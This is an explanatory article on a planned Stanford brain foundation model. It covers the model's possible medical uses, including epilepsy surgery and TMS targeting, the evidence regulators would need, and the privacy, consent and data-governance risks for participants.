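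### The medical uses the team has in mind

In 2025 Yamins told Weiler that the model could predict how the brain responds to possible test material for ADHD, epilepsy or depression. Researchers could try thousands of pictures, sounds and tasks on the computer and scan patients only with the most promising ones. The model could also simulate how a brain would have responded to a different psychiatric drug or to none.

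The model could also guide transcranial magnetic stimulation (TMS), in which a coil held against the head sends magnetic pulses into the cortex. Doctors use TMS for depression when drugs have failed, but Yamins said that people "don't know how to point them exactly right now". He wants the model to find the position and settings that work best with the least treatment. His question to Chan about where to perturb a diseased brain to make it healthy is a more general version of this problem.

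The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute treats all of this as a long-term aim and gives no dates. In the near term, it promises only a model of brain function that scientists can test, challenge and improve.

Choosing test material is the most realistic of these uses, because an encoding model predicts responses to pictures and sounds. The team would still need recordings from patients. With scans of people with and without ADHD, it could use the model to search for clips on which the two groups' predicted responses differ most. If the team had scans only of healthy people, it could find clips that produce strong, reliable responses, but it could not tell which of them would reveal ADHD.

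### Why films don't show how brain regions affect each other

Researchers who show people a film can learn how it affects the brain because they control what is on the screen. Learning how one brain region affects another is much harder, since they don't control the activity of any region.

Two hypothetical brains each contain regions A and B. In the first, A responds to the film and drives B, which responds 80% as strongly as A. In the second, A and B have no connection. A third region, C, responds to the film and drives A at full strength and B at 80%.

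| Event | First brain: A drives B | Second brain: C drives A and B |
|---|---|---|
| A face appears | A rises by 10, B by 8 | A rises by 10, B by 8 |
| Music plays | A rises by 5, B by 4 | A rises by 5, B by 4 |
| A magnetic pulse raises A by 10 | B rises by 8 | B does not change |

A and B respond to any film the same way in both brains, so a model could learn either wiring and get the same score on every new film. But if a patient needs more activity in B and the doctor can reach only A, stimulating A will increase B's activity in the first brain and not in the second.

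Recording C as well might not help, because C could also be active in the first brain, sending a signal to A that A then passes to B. Timing can also mislead: if C's signal in the second brain takes 20 milliseconds longer to reach B than to reach A, B will follow A by 20 milliseconds, just as it would if A were driving it.

Activity in real regions doesn't match perfectly, which gives researchers some clues. If region A often fluctuates at random and region B never follows, A probably doesn't drive B. But scanner noise can make two connected regions appear to fluctuate separately, and a real brain has hundreds of regions, many connected in both directions.

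Some encoding models have no connections between regions. TRIBE v2 predicts every point on the cortex in parallel from the film, so changing its prediction for A doesn't change its prediction for B. Stanford could build connections into its model, but many different sets of connections would fit the film recordings equally well.

### Recordings that would close the gap

The most direct solution is to stimulate A and record the response in B. Researchers can do this in healthy people by placing a specially made TMS coil inside an MRI scanner. They could not do it with the MEG helmet, because a TMS pulse of about 1 tesla is tens of millions of times stronger than the fields the helmet's sensors can measure. EEG can record the fast response instead. TMS directly reaches only the outer few centimetres of the brain, so researchers can't use it to test the effect of stimulating a deep region such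 as the hippocampus.

Implanted electrodes can reach deep regions. In 2020 William Thompson and colleagues, including Poldrack, published fMRI scans of 26 people with epilepsy, taken while electrodes in their brains delivered small currents. The data are public, so Stanford could use them to check the connections in its model. But there were too few patients to train a model on how the whole brain is connected, and they had electrodes only where their doctors needed them.

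To simulate drugs, the team would need scans of the same people after a drug and after a placebo, preferably at several doses. Since many antidepressants take weeks to work, a scan after one tablet would miss much of the effect. Some drugs also act on blood vessels, which can change the fMRI signal even if the neurons behave as before. Stanford's use of both fMRI and MEG scanners would help, because MEG does not depend on blood flow.

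The project page includes no plans for any of these recordings, though they could appear in the nine campaigns that the institute has yet to describe. The team would not need thousands of hours of them, because the model would already have learned a great deal from film recordings about what each region responds to. A smaller set of stimulation experiments could then help determine which regions drive which others.

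### From an average brain to one patient

Suppose a treatment lowers patients' depression scores by 5 points on average. Every patient might improve by 5 points, or half might improve by 10 and the rest not at all. In the second case, a doctor would want to know which half a patient belongs to, but could not find out from a model of the average response. In an interview in MedicalExpo's *Neuroscience*, Viktor Jirsa, a neuroscientist at Aix-Marseille University who builds brain models for epilepsy patients, calls this the biggest problem. Two patients with the same symptoms and history can respond differently because their brains differ in anatomy, physiology and connections.

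Stanford's participants will probably be mostly healthy, but researchers could adapt the shared model to a patient by fine-tuning it, which means briefly continuing its training on that person's scans. Meta did this to adapt TRIBE v2 to new people. Shailee Jain, who studies surgeons' recordings of single neurons, describes a similar plan in UCSF Magazine's *Building a silicon brain*. She would train a network on many people and then adapt it to any patient.

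Fine-tuning can teach the model details about a patient's brain, such as where the language areas are or how strongly those areas respond, but not how the patient will respond to a treatment they have never had. To predict that, the model would also have to learn from many other patients whose doctors scanned them before treatment and recorded whether they got better. It might then find that people whose brains respond in a certain way tend to benefit.

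Such a model could easily learn to detect something other than the illness. Patients often take medication and may move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers do. If the patients in a study were also scanned at a different hospital from the volunteers, the model could learn to recognise the hospital's scanner.

Researchers would also have to follow patients for months after they leave the scanner. The laboratory of Ehsan Adeli, a psychiatry professor in Stanford's consortium, already uses cameras and other sensors to look for changes in movement and behaviour that could be early signs of dementia (Weiler, 2026, *Could computer vision help spot dementia early?*). Similar measurements could show how a patient fares in daily life, although Stanford has not announced plans to combine them with the brain model.

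### Brain models for epilepsy surgery

About 30% of people with epilepsy continue to have seizures after trying two suitable drugs, according to *Multimodal neuroimaging fusion in presurgical evaluation of drug-resistant epilepsy* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Surgeons can sometimes stop the seizures by removing the epileptogenic zone, the smallest area of cortex whose removal would end them. No test shows this zone directly, so doctors infer its location from scans, symptoms and often implanted electrodes. About 50% to 70% of patients become free of seizures after surgery, according to *Epilepsy surgery outcomes and their determinants* (Avigdor, Ho and colleagues, 2026).

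Jirsa's team developed the Virtual Epileptic Patient to help doctors find the zone. It is much closer to a digital twin in the strict sense than Stanford's model would be, because the team builds a new one for each patient:

1. MRI scans supply the shape of the patient's brain and a map of its main nerve-fibre connections.
2. The software divides the brain into regions and gives each one equations that can produce a seizure. An adjustable number sets how easily the region starts one.
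3. The software compares simulated seizures with the patient's real ones, which implanted electrodes have recorded. It then estimates how likely each region is to belong to the epileptogenic zone, as *Electroencephalography derived connectivity informing epilepsy surgical planning* explains.
4. The researchers can remove a region from the model and run the seizure again.

The modelling takes about 48 hours, not counting the scans. Jirsa told MedicalExpo that surgeons can operate on a real brain only once but can try a thousand different operations on the model.

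Zhao and colleagues report a test on 53 past patients in which the model had a precision of 0.6, meaning that doctors had also identified six of every ten regions it identified as epileptogenic. The other four could be the model's mistakes or regions that the doctors had missed. To avoid this ambiguity, Dollomaja, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual epilepsy patient cohort*, created 30 simulated patients, based on real ones, in whom the correct zone is known. However, a method that works on simulated seizures may do worse on real ones.

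Of the 53 patients, 25 had undergone surgery, so the researchers could also compare the regions the model identified with the tissue surgeons had removed. Surgeons had left about 41% of the model's regions in place in patients who still had seizures afterwards, compared with about 3% in seizure-free patients, according to Physics World's *Virtual brain helps improve the outcome of epilepsy surgery*. This suggests that some operations failed because surgeons missed regions the model would have identified. But a larger operation removes more of any set of regions and may also be more likely to stop the seizures, so the difference doesn't prove that the model chose the right ones.

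A smaller study used MEG, one of Stanford's two methods. *An individual data-driven virtual resection model based on epileptic network dynamics* describes brain models of 24 children who had already had surgery. For each child, the model identified one volume of brain as the best candidate for removal. The result agreed with the outcome of the operation in 19 cases, or 79%. With so few children, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 93%.

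### The EPINOV trial

The EPINOV trial in France can provide much stronger evidence, because it assigns patients at random. Doctors plan surgery with the Virtual Epileptic Patient's results for one group and without them for the other. Veeva's *Improving epilepsy surgery management and prognosis using virtual epileptic patient software* lists 356 participants from 11 epilepsy centres, all of whom have electrodes implanted to record their seizures. An operation counts as a success if the patient has no seizures for a year.

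With 178 patients in each group, the trial has about an 80% chance of detecting a benefit if 50% of the comparison group and 65% of the other group become free of seizures. It could easily miss a smaller benefit, particularly because some patients may never have the operation. Doctors were free to disregard the model, so the trial tests whether the information helps them rather than how accurate the model is.

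As of early December 2026, the trial's organisers have not published a comparison of the two groups. The evaluation was due to end in late 2026, with the analysis to follow. EBRAINS's *EPINOV Clinical Trial* summarises the first insights, which Jirsa presented at a 2025 meeting. In one of two case studies, a simulation with the model suggested that surgeons could have stopped the seizures by removing less tissue, but nobody can repeat the operation to check.

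A good result for the Virtual Epileptic Patient would tell us little about Stanford's model. The Virtual Epileptic Patient starts with a measured map of brain connections and equations for seizures, so removing a region from the model has a clear meaning. It is also fitted to electrode recordings of the patient's own seizures. Stanford's network would be trained mainly on scans of people watching and listening, and would have no built-in description of how a seizure spreads.

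Stanford's model might help with a different part of the same operation: locating the patient's language and memory areas so that surgeons can avoid damaging them. Doctors already use fMRI for this, but the patient has to perform tasks in the scanner, which Zhao and colleagues note can be difficult for children. A model that has learned from 100 people how language areas respond to speech might be able to locate them in a child who simply watches a film. This use would not require the model to predict the effect of stimulation, and doctors could check its map against existing tests.

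### Scan-guided stimulation for depression

Researchers have already used brain scans to aim TMS for depression, but with much simpler methods than a foundation model. The usual target is the left dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, and doctors have often located it by measuring a fixed distance across the scalp.

In a 2022 Stanford trial, Eleanor Cole and colleagues chose the target by scanning each patient at rest with fMRI. They looked for the spot within that area whose activity was most strongly opposed to that of the subgenual cingulate, a deeper region involved in depression. Patients then had ten short sessions a day for five days. Four weeks later, depression scores had fallen by an average of 52.5% in the 14 people who received real stimulation and by 11.1% in the 15 who received a sham version. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the treatment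 that year.

The difference is very large for such a small trial, but it doesn't show how much the scans contributed. The real treatment also involved far more stimulation per day than usual, and nobody in the trial received the same intensive schedule at a standard target.

A larger British trial compared two ways of choosing the target. Richard Morriss and colleagues (2024) gave TMS to 255 people whose depression had not responded to other treatments. For half of them, the researchers chose a standard target on an anatomical scan. For the others, they used fMRI to estimate where another region, the right anterior insula, most strongly influenced the prefrontal cortex. Both groups improved, and their average depression scores over the next 26 weeks were almost the same, so there was no sign that the fMRI method helped more. However, the groups also received different patterns of pulses,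 so the trial did not test targeting alone.

Both trials chose targets from recordings of people at rest, so their maps can't show whether one region drives another or a third region drives both. A trial can show that a treatment works even if the theory behind its target is wrong. But if researchers know little about why one target is better than another, they would have to test each new idea on patients. Stanford's model could help if it learned the effects of stimulation well enough to rule out poor targets before those tests.

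### What doctors and regulators would need to see

A model that guides treatment has to do more than predict scans accurately. Zhao and colleagues point out that doctors can become more confident about where seizures begin without making more patients seizure-free. The researchers consider personalised models such as the Virtual Epileptic Patient largely experimental, and advise treating accuracy figures based on past patients at a single hospital as upper limits.

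The Stanford team could start with past patients, but would then have to stop changing the model and record its predictions for new patients at other hospitals before anyone knew the outcomes. For a diagnostic test, the new patients should resemble the people who will take it. Suppose a test detects 80% of people with a disorder and wrongly flags 20% of those without it. In a study of 50 patients and 50 healthy people, 80% of the people it flags have the disorder. If only 50 of 1,000 people have the disorder, the test flags 40 of those 50 and 190 of the others, so only 17% of the people it flags have the disorder.

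For treatment, the best evidence would come from a randomised trial. If the model were used to choose TMS targets, both groups should receive the same number and pattern of pulses, and only the location should differ. Neither the patients nor the people scoring their symptoms should know who is in which group. If half of patients respond to the standard target, detecting an increase to 60% would take nearly 400 people per group, several times more than Stanford plans to scan in the whole project.

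Regulators would be involved before and after such a trial. The French authority approved EPINOV after two pilot studies, according to Medical Device Network. Even a successful trial would not be enough for hospitals to adopt the epilepsy software. The company VB Tech is turning it into a commercial product, and its chief executive, Jean-Marc Ferrier, said at the 2025 meeting that further clinical studies would have to validate the commercial version first.

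In the United States, software that analyses brain scans to guide diagnosis or treatment generally counts as a medical device. The FDA's 2023 guidance on the credibility of computer models covers models based on physical or biological principles, but not stand-alone machine-learning models like the one Stanford is planning. A company that wanted to sell Stanford's model for clinical use would have to rely heavily on tests with patients. Fine-tuning would give each patient a slightly different model, so the company would need to show that the whole procedure works reliably, including when a patient falls asleep or moves during the scan.

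EPINOV began in 2019, and its final results were still pending at the end of 2026. If Stanford finishes recording in late 2031 and a comparable trial starts immediately, its results would arrive around 2039.

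## What do participants risk, and who controls the data?

Volunteers for the Stanford project would provide far more brain data than most research participants do, and other scientists could keep copies for decades. No one is known to have identified a volunteer from shared brain scans outside academic tests. But one person is easier to pick out among 100, each with 140 hours of recordings, than among thousands with half an hour each. Stanford will control the data at first and has not yet published its terms for sharing them.

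### What Stanford has promised to share

The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute promises datasets with "appropriate public or controlled access". Anyone can download public data, but researchers have to apply for controlled data and usually sign an agreement not to try to identify the participants. The institute also promises open-source models and code, the experimental tasks, and common tests for comparing models.

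The institute has not published a licence, release dates or rules for participants who change their minds. It says the data and models will be free for "researchers worldwide", which may or may not include researchers at companies. Open-source licences usually allow commercial use, so a company could probably build a product on the model, but the recordings could have stricter terms.

OpenNeuro, a brain-imaging archive that Stanford supports, releases its datasets under a public-domain licence after a six-month embargo, according to Recherche Data Gouv's *OpenNeuro*. Anyone can then use the data for any purpose, and the researchers who uploaded it can't revoke that permission.

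### Recognising a face

A detailed MRI scan of the head includes the face, which software can reconstruct and compare with photographs. *Measuring the Potential Risk of Re‐identification of Imaging Research Participants* (Prakaashana, Savvides and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 182 people. Free software matched as many as 59% of them to the right scan, and a commercial product had reached 98% in earlier work.

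Researchers therefore usually remove the face from a scan before they share it, which is called defacing. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* (Jwa, Koyejo and Poldrack, 2024) discusses a test of this on 157 people. Face-recognition software still matched about 10% of the scans defaced with two common tools, mostly because part of the face remained. With a third tool, the figure was 3%. When the testers filled in the missing parts with an average face, the software matched between 28% and 38% of the scans.

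Jwa and colleagues then simulated a search through more people. The success rate for defaced scans fell from 9.6% among 157 people to 0.8% among 6,500 and 0.03% among 865,000, roughly the number of adults aged 20 to 49 around Pittsburgh. Filling in the removed part of the face raised those rates to 37.6%, 8.6% and 0.6%. The simulation used artificial features instead of real faces, so these figures are approximate.

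The largest numbers apply to a stranger who has to search a whole city. Someone who knows that a friend took part in the Stanford project would have only about 100 scans to search, and Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that this makes identification easier. Many relatives and coworkers will know, since participants will be visiting the scanners for years. They might not need the face, because a group of about 100 may include only one person of a given age and sex, and a public list of these details could be enough. Publishing only broad age bands would reduce this risk.

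Defacing also makes it harder to work out where the MEG sensors were in relation to the brain, because researchers often use the nose and ears to do this. The Stanford team could calculate the sensor positions itself and release them with the defaced scan. Defacing should have little effect on measurements of the brain. The Alzheimer's study ADNI-4 adopted it after testing it on 183 scans and finding only small effects on its routine analyses, according to *Implementation and Validation of Face De‐Identification (de‐facing) in ADNI‐4*.

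### Matching one brain scan to another

Brain scans can be matched to the same person even when they don't show the face. One method compares connectivity, the pattern of which regions become more and less active together. cbarbano used it to match 1,649 people across separate visits and was right 72% of the time, compared with 0.06% by chance. Matching by anatomy can be more accurate. In *Cross-Dataset Linkage of Brain MRI using Image Similarity Measures*, Sharma, Pölönen and colleagues (2026) removed everything but the brain from each scan and still matched people almost perfectly across different scanners and dates.

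Neuroscientists often call this "fingerprinting", a word that became popular after a 2015 study of connectivity, according to *Connectome brain fingerprinting* (2025). To put a name to a scan, an attacker must match it to another scan of the same person that has the name attached, such as one from a hospital's records.

In *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026) consider it an important protection that few public scans have names attached. Poldrack is an exception, as he has published many scans of his own brain. The experts rated how likely it is that a person could be identified from each of 34 types of brain data, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The table gives their ratings for some types Stanford is likely to produce.

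| Type of data | Likelihood of naming the person | Likelihood of telling the person apart from others |
|---|---|---|
| Structural MRI with the face | 4 | 5 |
| Structural MRI without the face | 2 | 4 |
| Raw fMRI | 2 | 3 |
| fMRI connectivity | 2 | 4 |
| Raw MEG | 2 | 3 |
| MEG connectivity | 2 | 4 |
| fMRI maps of activity during a task | 1 | 2 |

The experts based their ratings on judgement, not measured probabilities, and did not rate very long recordings separately. They advise researchers to consider the strength of the scanner's magnet, because a strong one might produce an fMRI image detailed enough to show the participant's face. Nobody has yet recognised anyone from such an image, but the concern applies to scanners like Stanford's 7T.

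Matching a participant's scans across studies can be harmful even without a name. If a Stanford participant had also joined a public study of depression, someone could link the two sets of scans and learn the participant's diagnosis. A friend who later worked out which Stanford recordings were the participant's would learn the diagnosis too.

### Health and personal traits

Scans can reveal things participants never told the researchers. In *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI*, Bajar, Arcolezi and colleagues (2026) used five existing neural networks to turn brain scans into lists of numbers. From the lists alone, they could predict a person's recorded sex with up to 95.5% accuracy and match scans of the same person up to 99% of the time. Sharing these lists instead of the scans is therefore not enough to keep participants anonymous.

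Health information is more sensitive. In a 2009 review of MRI studies, Zoe Morris and colleagues found an unexpected abnormality in about one in 37 people without symptoms. Researchers may also learn to detect diseases much earlier, so someone who agrees to share scans today can't know what those scans will later reveal. In November 2026, the Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute publicised a study suggesting that brain activity may predict Alzheimer's years before memory problems appear.

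The damage also depends on how others can use the information. The US Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act bars employers and health insurers from using genetic data against people. Jwa and colleagues have proposed a similar law for brain data, which would protect participants even if someone identified them.

In Stanford's first campaign, voice recordings could be a more immediate risk than brain scans. Participants will describe what they experienced, and a friend could recognise their voice without special software. The descriptions may also include personal memories. Stanford could keep the audio private and release edited transcripts, but it has not said what it will do.

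### Decoding what someone saw or heard

In 2023 Jerry Tang and colleagues at the University of Texas at Austin trained a separate decoder for each of three people, using 16 hours of fMRI recorded while that person listened to stories. The decoder could produce a rough paraphrase of a new story that the person heard or silently imagined telling. A decoder trained on other people's scans did barely better than chance. Participants could defeat their own decoder by silently naming animals or telling themselves a different story.

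Decoders now need less data from each person. In 2025 Tang and Alexander Huth reduced the personal training to about an hour by aligning a new person's brain responses with those of people they had scanned for much longer. The new person could watch silent films instead of listening to stories during that training, although the results were less accurate. In 2024 Paul Scotti and colleagues had reconstructed photographs using an hour of a new person's 7T scans, after training their decoder on seven other people.

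In 2025 a team at Meta also used MEG to decode sentences as volunteers typed them, getting 32% of the characters wrong on average and 19% for the best participants. In all these experiments, the volunteers cooperated and had to stay in or under a large scanner, so none of the methods could read the thoughts of an unwilling person on the street.

Each Stanford participant could provide about 70 hours of fMRI, more than four times as much as each of Tang's first volunteers did. Anyone with access to the recordings could train a decoder for each participant, but they would have to scan that person again to decode new thoughts.

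Someone with the shared recordings could also run a decoder on them, but it would mostly recover the film, which is already known. It might pick up some of what a participant was silently remembering, though this is harder to decode because there is no film or story to check the result against. Better methods developed after the data are public could reveal more.

The recordings could also affect people who never volunteered, because newer decoders work by comparing a new person with others who have spent many hours in a scanner. A public collection of recordings from 100 such people could help a patient who can't speak, but it would also make it easier to decode the brain activity of anyone else who enters a scanner.

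### Can a trained model leak its participants' data?

Neural networks sometimes memorise their training examples. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got the language model GPT-2 to reproduce names and phone numbers from its training text. Pernet and colleagues cite studies in which networks that generate brain images memorised real scans. But nobody appears to have recovered a volunteer's recordings from an encoding model. Bajar's experiments don't show whether this is possible, because the networks had not been trained on the scans the team tried to match.

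The model's design could be a bigger privacy risk than memorisation. TRIBE v2, for example, has a separate final layer for each training participant, which describes how that person's brain responds. If Stanford released 100 such layers, someone with another scan of a participant watching a film could look for that person's layer by checking which one best predicted the scan. They could then use the layer to simulate the person's responses to other films.

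Stanford could avoid exposing participants' data by releasing only a layer that all participants share and withholding the personal layers. It could also ask outside specialists to try to extract participants' data before each release and publish what they find.

### Changing one's mind

Under US research rules, participants can leave a study at any time without penalty, but federal guidance lets researchers keep and analyse the data they have already collected. Stanford could promise in its consent form to delete a participant's data if they withdraw, although how much it could delete would depend on when they withdrew.

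| When the person withdraws | What Stanford could do | What could remain |
|---|---|---|
| Before any release | Delete the recordings | Results the team has already calculated |
| After a controlled release | Tell approved researchers to delete their copies | Copies that researchers fail to delete |
| After a public release | Remove the recordings from its own website | Every copy that others have downloaded |
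| After the model's release | Retrain without the person and publish a new version | Every downloaded copy of the old version |

The team might be able to remove a participant's data without repeating all of the training. If it saved a copy of the network after the initial training on video, which uses no data from participants, it would only have to repeat the training on brain recordings. Removing one of 100 participants should hardly change the model's predictions.

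The team also has to know which recordings belong to the person who is leaving. According to Jwa and colleagues, OpenNeuro requires researchers to destroy any key that links participants' names to their codes. This protects privacy, but afterwards nobody can reliably find a particular person's data and delete it. Stanford will need such a key for as long as participants return for recording sessions, so it could at least honour deletion requests until the sessions end.

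*The Open Brain Consent*, which offers model consent forms for sharing brain scans, describes a balance between keeping data useful and giving people control over their data. Stanford could ask participants to consent separately to the scans, to public sharing and to the release of a model trained on their data. Canadian ethics rules already call for separate consent to unspecified future uses. Stanford should also pay participants after each session, because a large payment at the end could make them feel they can't afford to quit.

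### Which rules apply

A university ethics board reviews research on people at Stanford, no matter who funds it. The project was still waiting for approval in November. The main federal rules, known as the Common Rule, cover federally funded research, so they may not formally bind a privately funded project, but university boards generally apply similar standards anyway.

The Common Rule gives participants less protection once the data leave Stanford. If other researchers can't readily identify the people in a dataset, their work on it doesn't count as research on human subjects, so they don't need new consent or another ethics review. Jwa and colleagues conclude that brain scans meet this standard when faces have been removed and names replaced with codes. Such scans also meet the standard of HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, which mainly covers hospitals, insurers and other healthcare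 organisations. For most later uses, the original consent form and Stanford's access terms would therefore be the main safeguards.

Several states have passed laws on neural data, but they are aimed mostly at companies:

- **California** added neural data to the sensitive information in its consumer privacy law from January 2025. The law covers for-profit businesses, so it does not apply to Stanford, a non-profit university. It also has an exemption for biomedical research that follows the Common Rule.
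- **Colorado** was the first state to act, in 2024. Its law can cover non-profit organisations, but only protects neural data that someone uses, or intends to use, to identify a person. It also exempts research on human subjects.
- **Montana** extended its genetic privacy law to data from neurotechnology in October 2025.
- **Connecticut** followed in July 2026, with exemptions for non-profit organisations and universities.

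These laws could matter if a company recorded its customers' brains and used Stanford's model to interpret the results, but they would do little for Stanford's own volunteers.

Three Democratic senators proposed the MIND Act in September 2025. The bill would direct the Federal Trade Commission to study how the US should protect neural data, but would not itself create new rights for research participants. It does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

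UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for strong protection of mental privacy and for free and informed consent, and it covers research as well as commercial products. But it is not legally binding, and the United States is due to leave UNESCO at the end of December 2026.

European researchers who download the data would have to consider stricter rules. The EU's privacy law protects coded data as long as someone could reasonably identify the person. Under 2026 guidelines from European regulators, summarised by Bajar and colleagues, anonymous data should not let anyone isolate a person's record, link it to other records or infer new facts about the person. Recordings as long as Stanford's would probably fail at least one of these tests. Pernet and colleagues point out that isolating a record does not by itself make the person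 identifiable, so European lawyers may disagree about individual datasets.

In *Risk-calibrated sharing of human brain data*, Hendriks, Beckel-Mitchener and colleagues recommend matching protections to how likely participants are to be identified and what others could infer from the data. Stanford could sensibly make activity maps averaged over many people public and require an application for full recordings, head scans and voices. This would slow some researchers down, but Stanford could loosen the terms later, and it could never take back data it had already made public.

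### What private funding changes

Donors can support a five-year plan before it has produced results. A team that relied on public grants would have to persuade reviewers first and might need several awards to cover the same work. Private money also comes with fewer public requirements. Since 2023, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) has required the researchers it funds to follow a plan for managing and sharing their data. The NIH also protects participants in those studies against demands for their data in court. Stanford can write a similar plan and apply for the same legal protection, but neither is automatic with private funding.

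Universities often keep the size of a gift private, sometimes at the donor's request. But in May 2026, Stanford University's *Gift advances research into brain resilience and aging* (2026) disclosed a $90 million donation for the same institute's research on ageing. Without a figure for the digital twin project, participants can't judge whether there is enough money to keep their data secure and run a committee that reviews access requests, especially after the first five years.

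Stanford has not said whether its donors have any role in running the project, whereas the Paris-led project lists its funder, Meta, on its executive committee. It is reasonable to ask about the donors' role because both of Stanford's donor families have links to companies that could benefit from AI research. Mark Stevens has long been a director of Nvidia, which makes the chips that Yamins's team used, and Clara Wu Tsai is married to a co-founder of Alibaba, which develops AI models. There is no sign that either link has influenced the project. Stanford could remove most of the doubt by publishing who approves requests for the data, who will own any patents and whether donors or their companies get early access.
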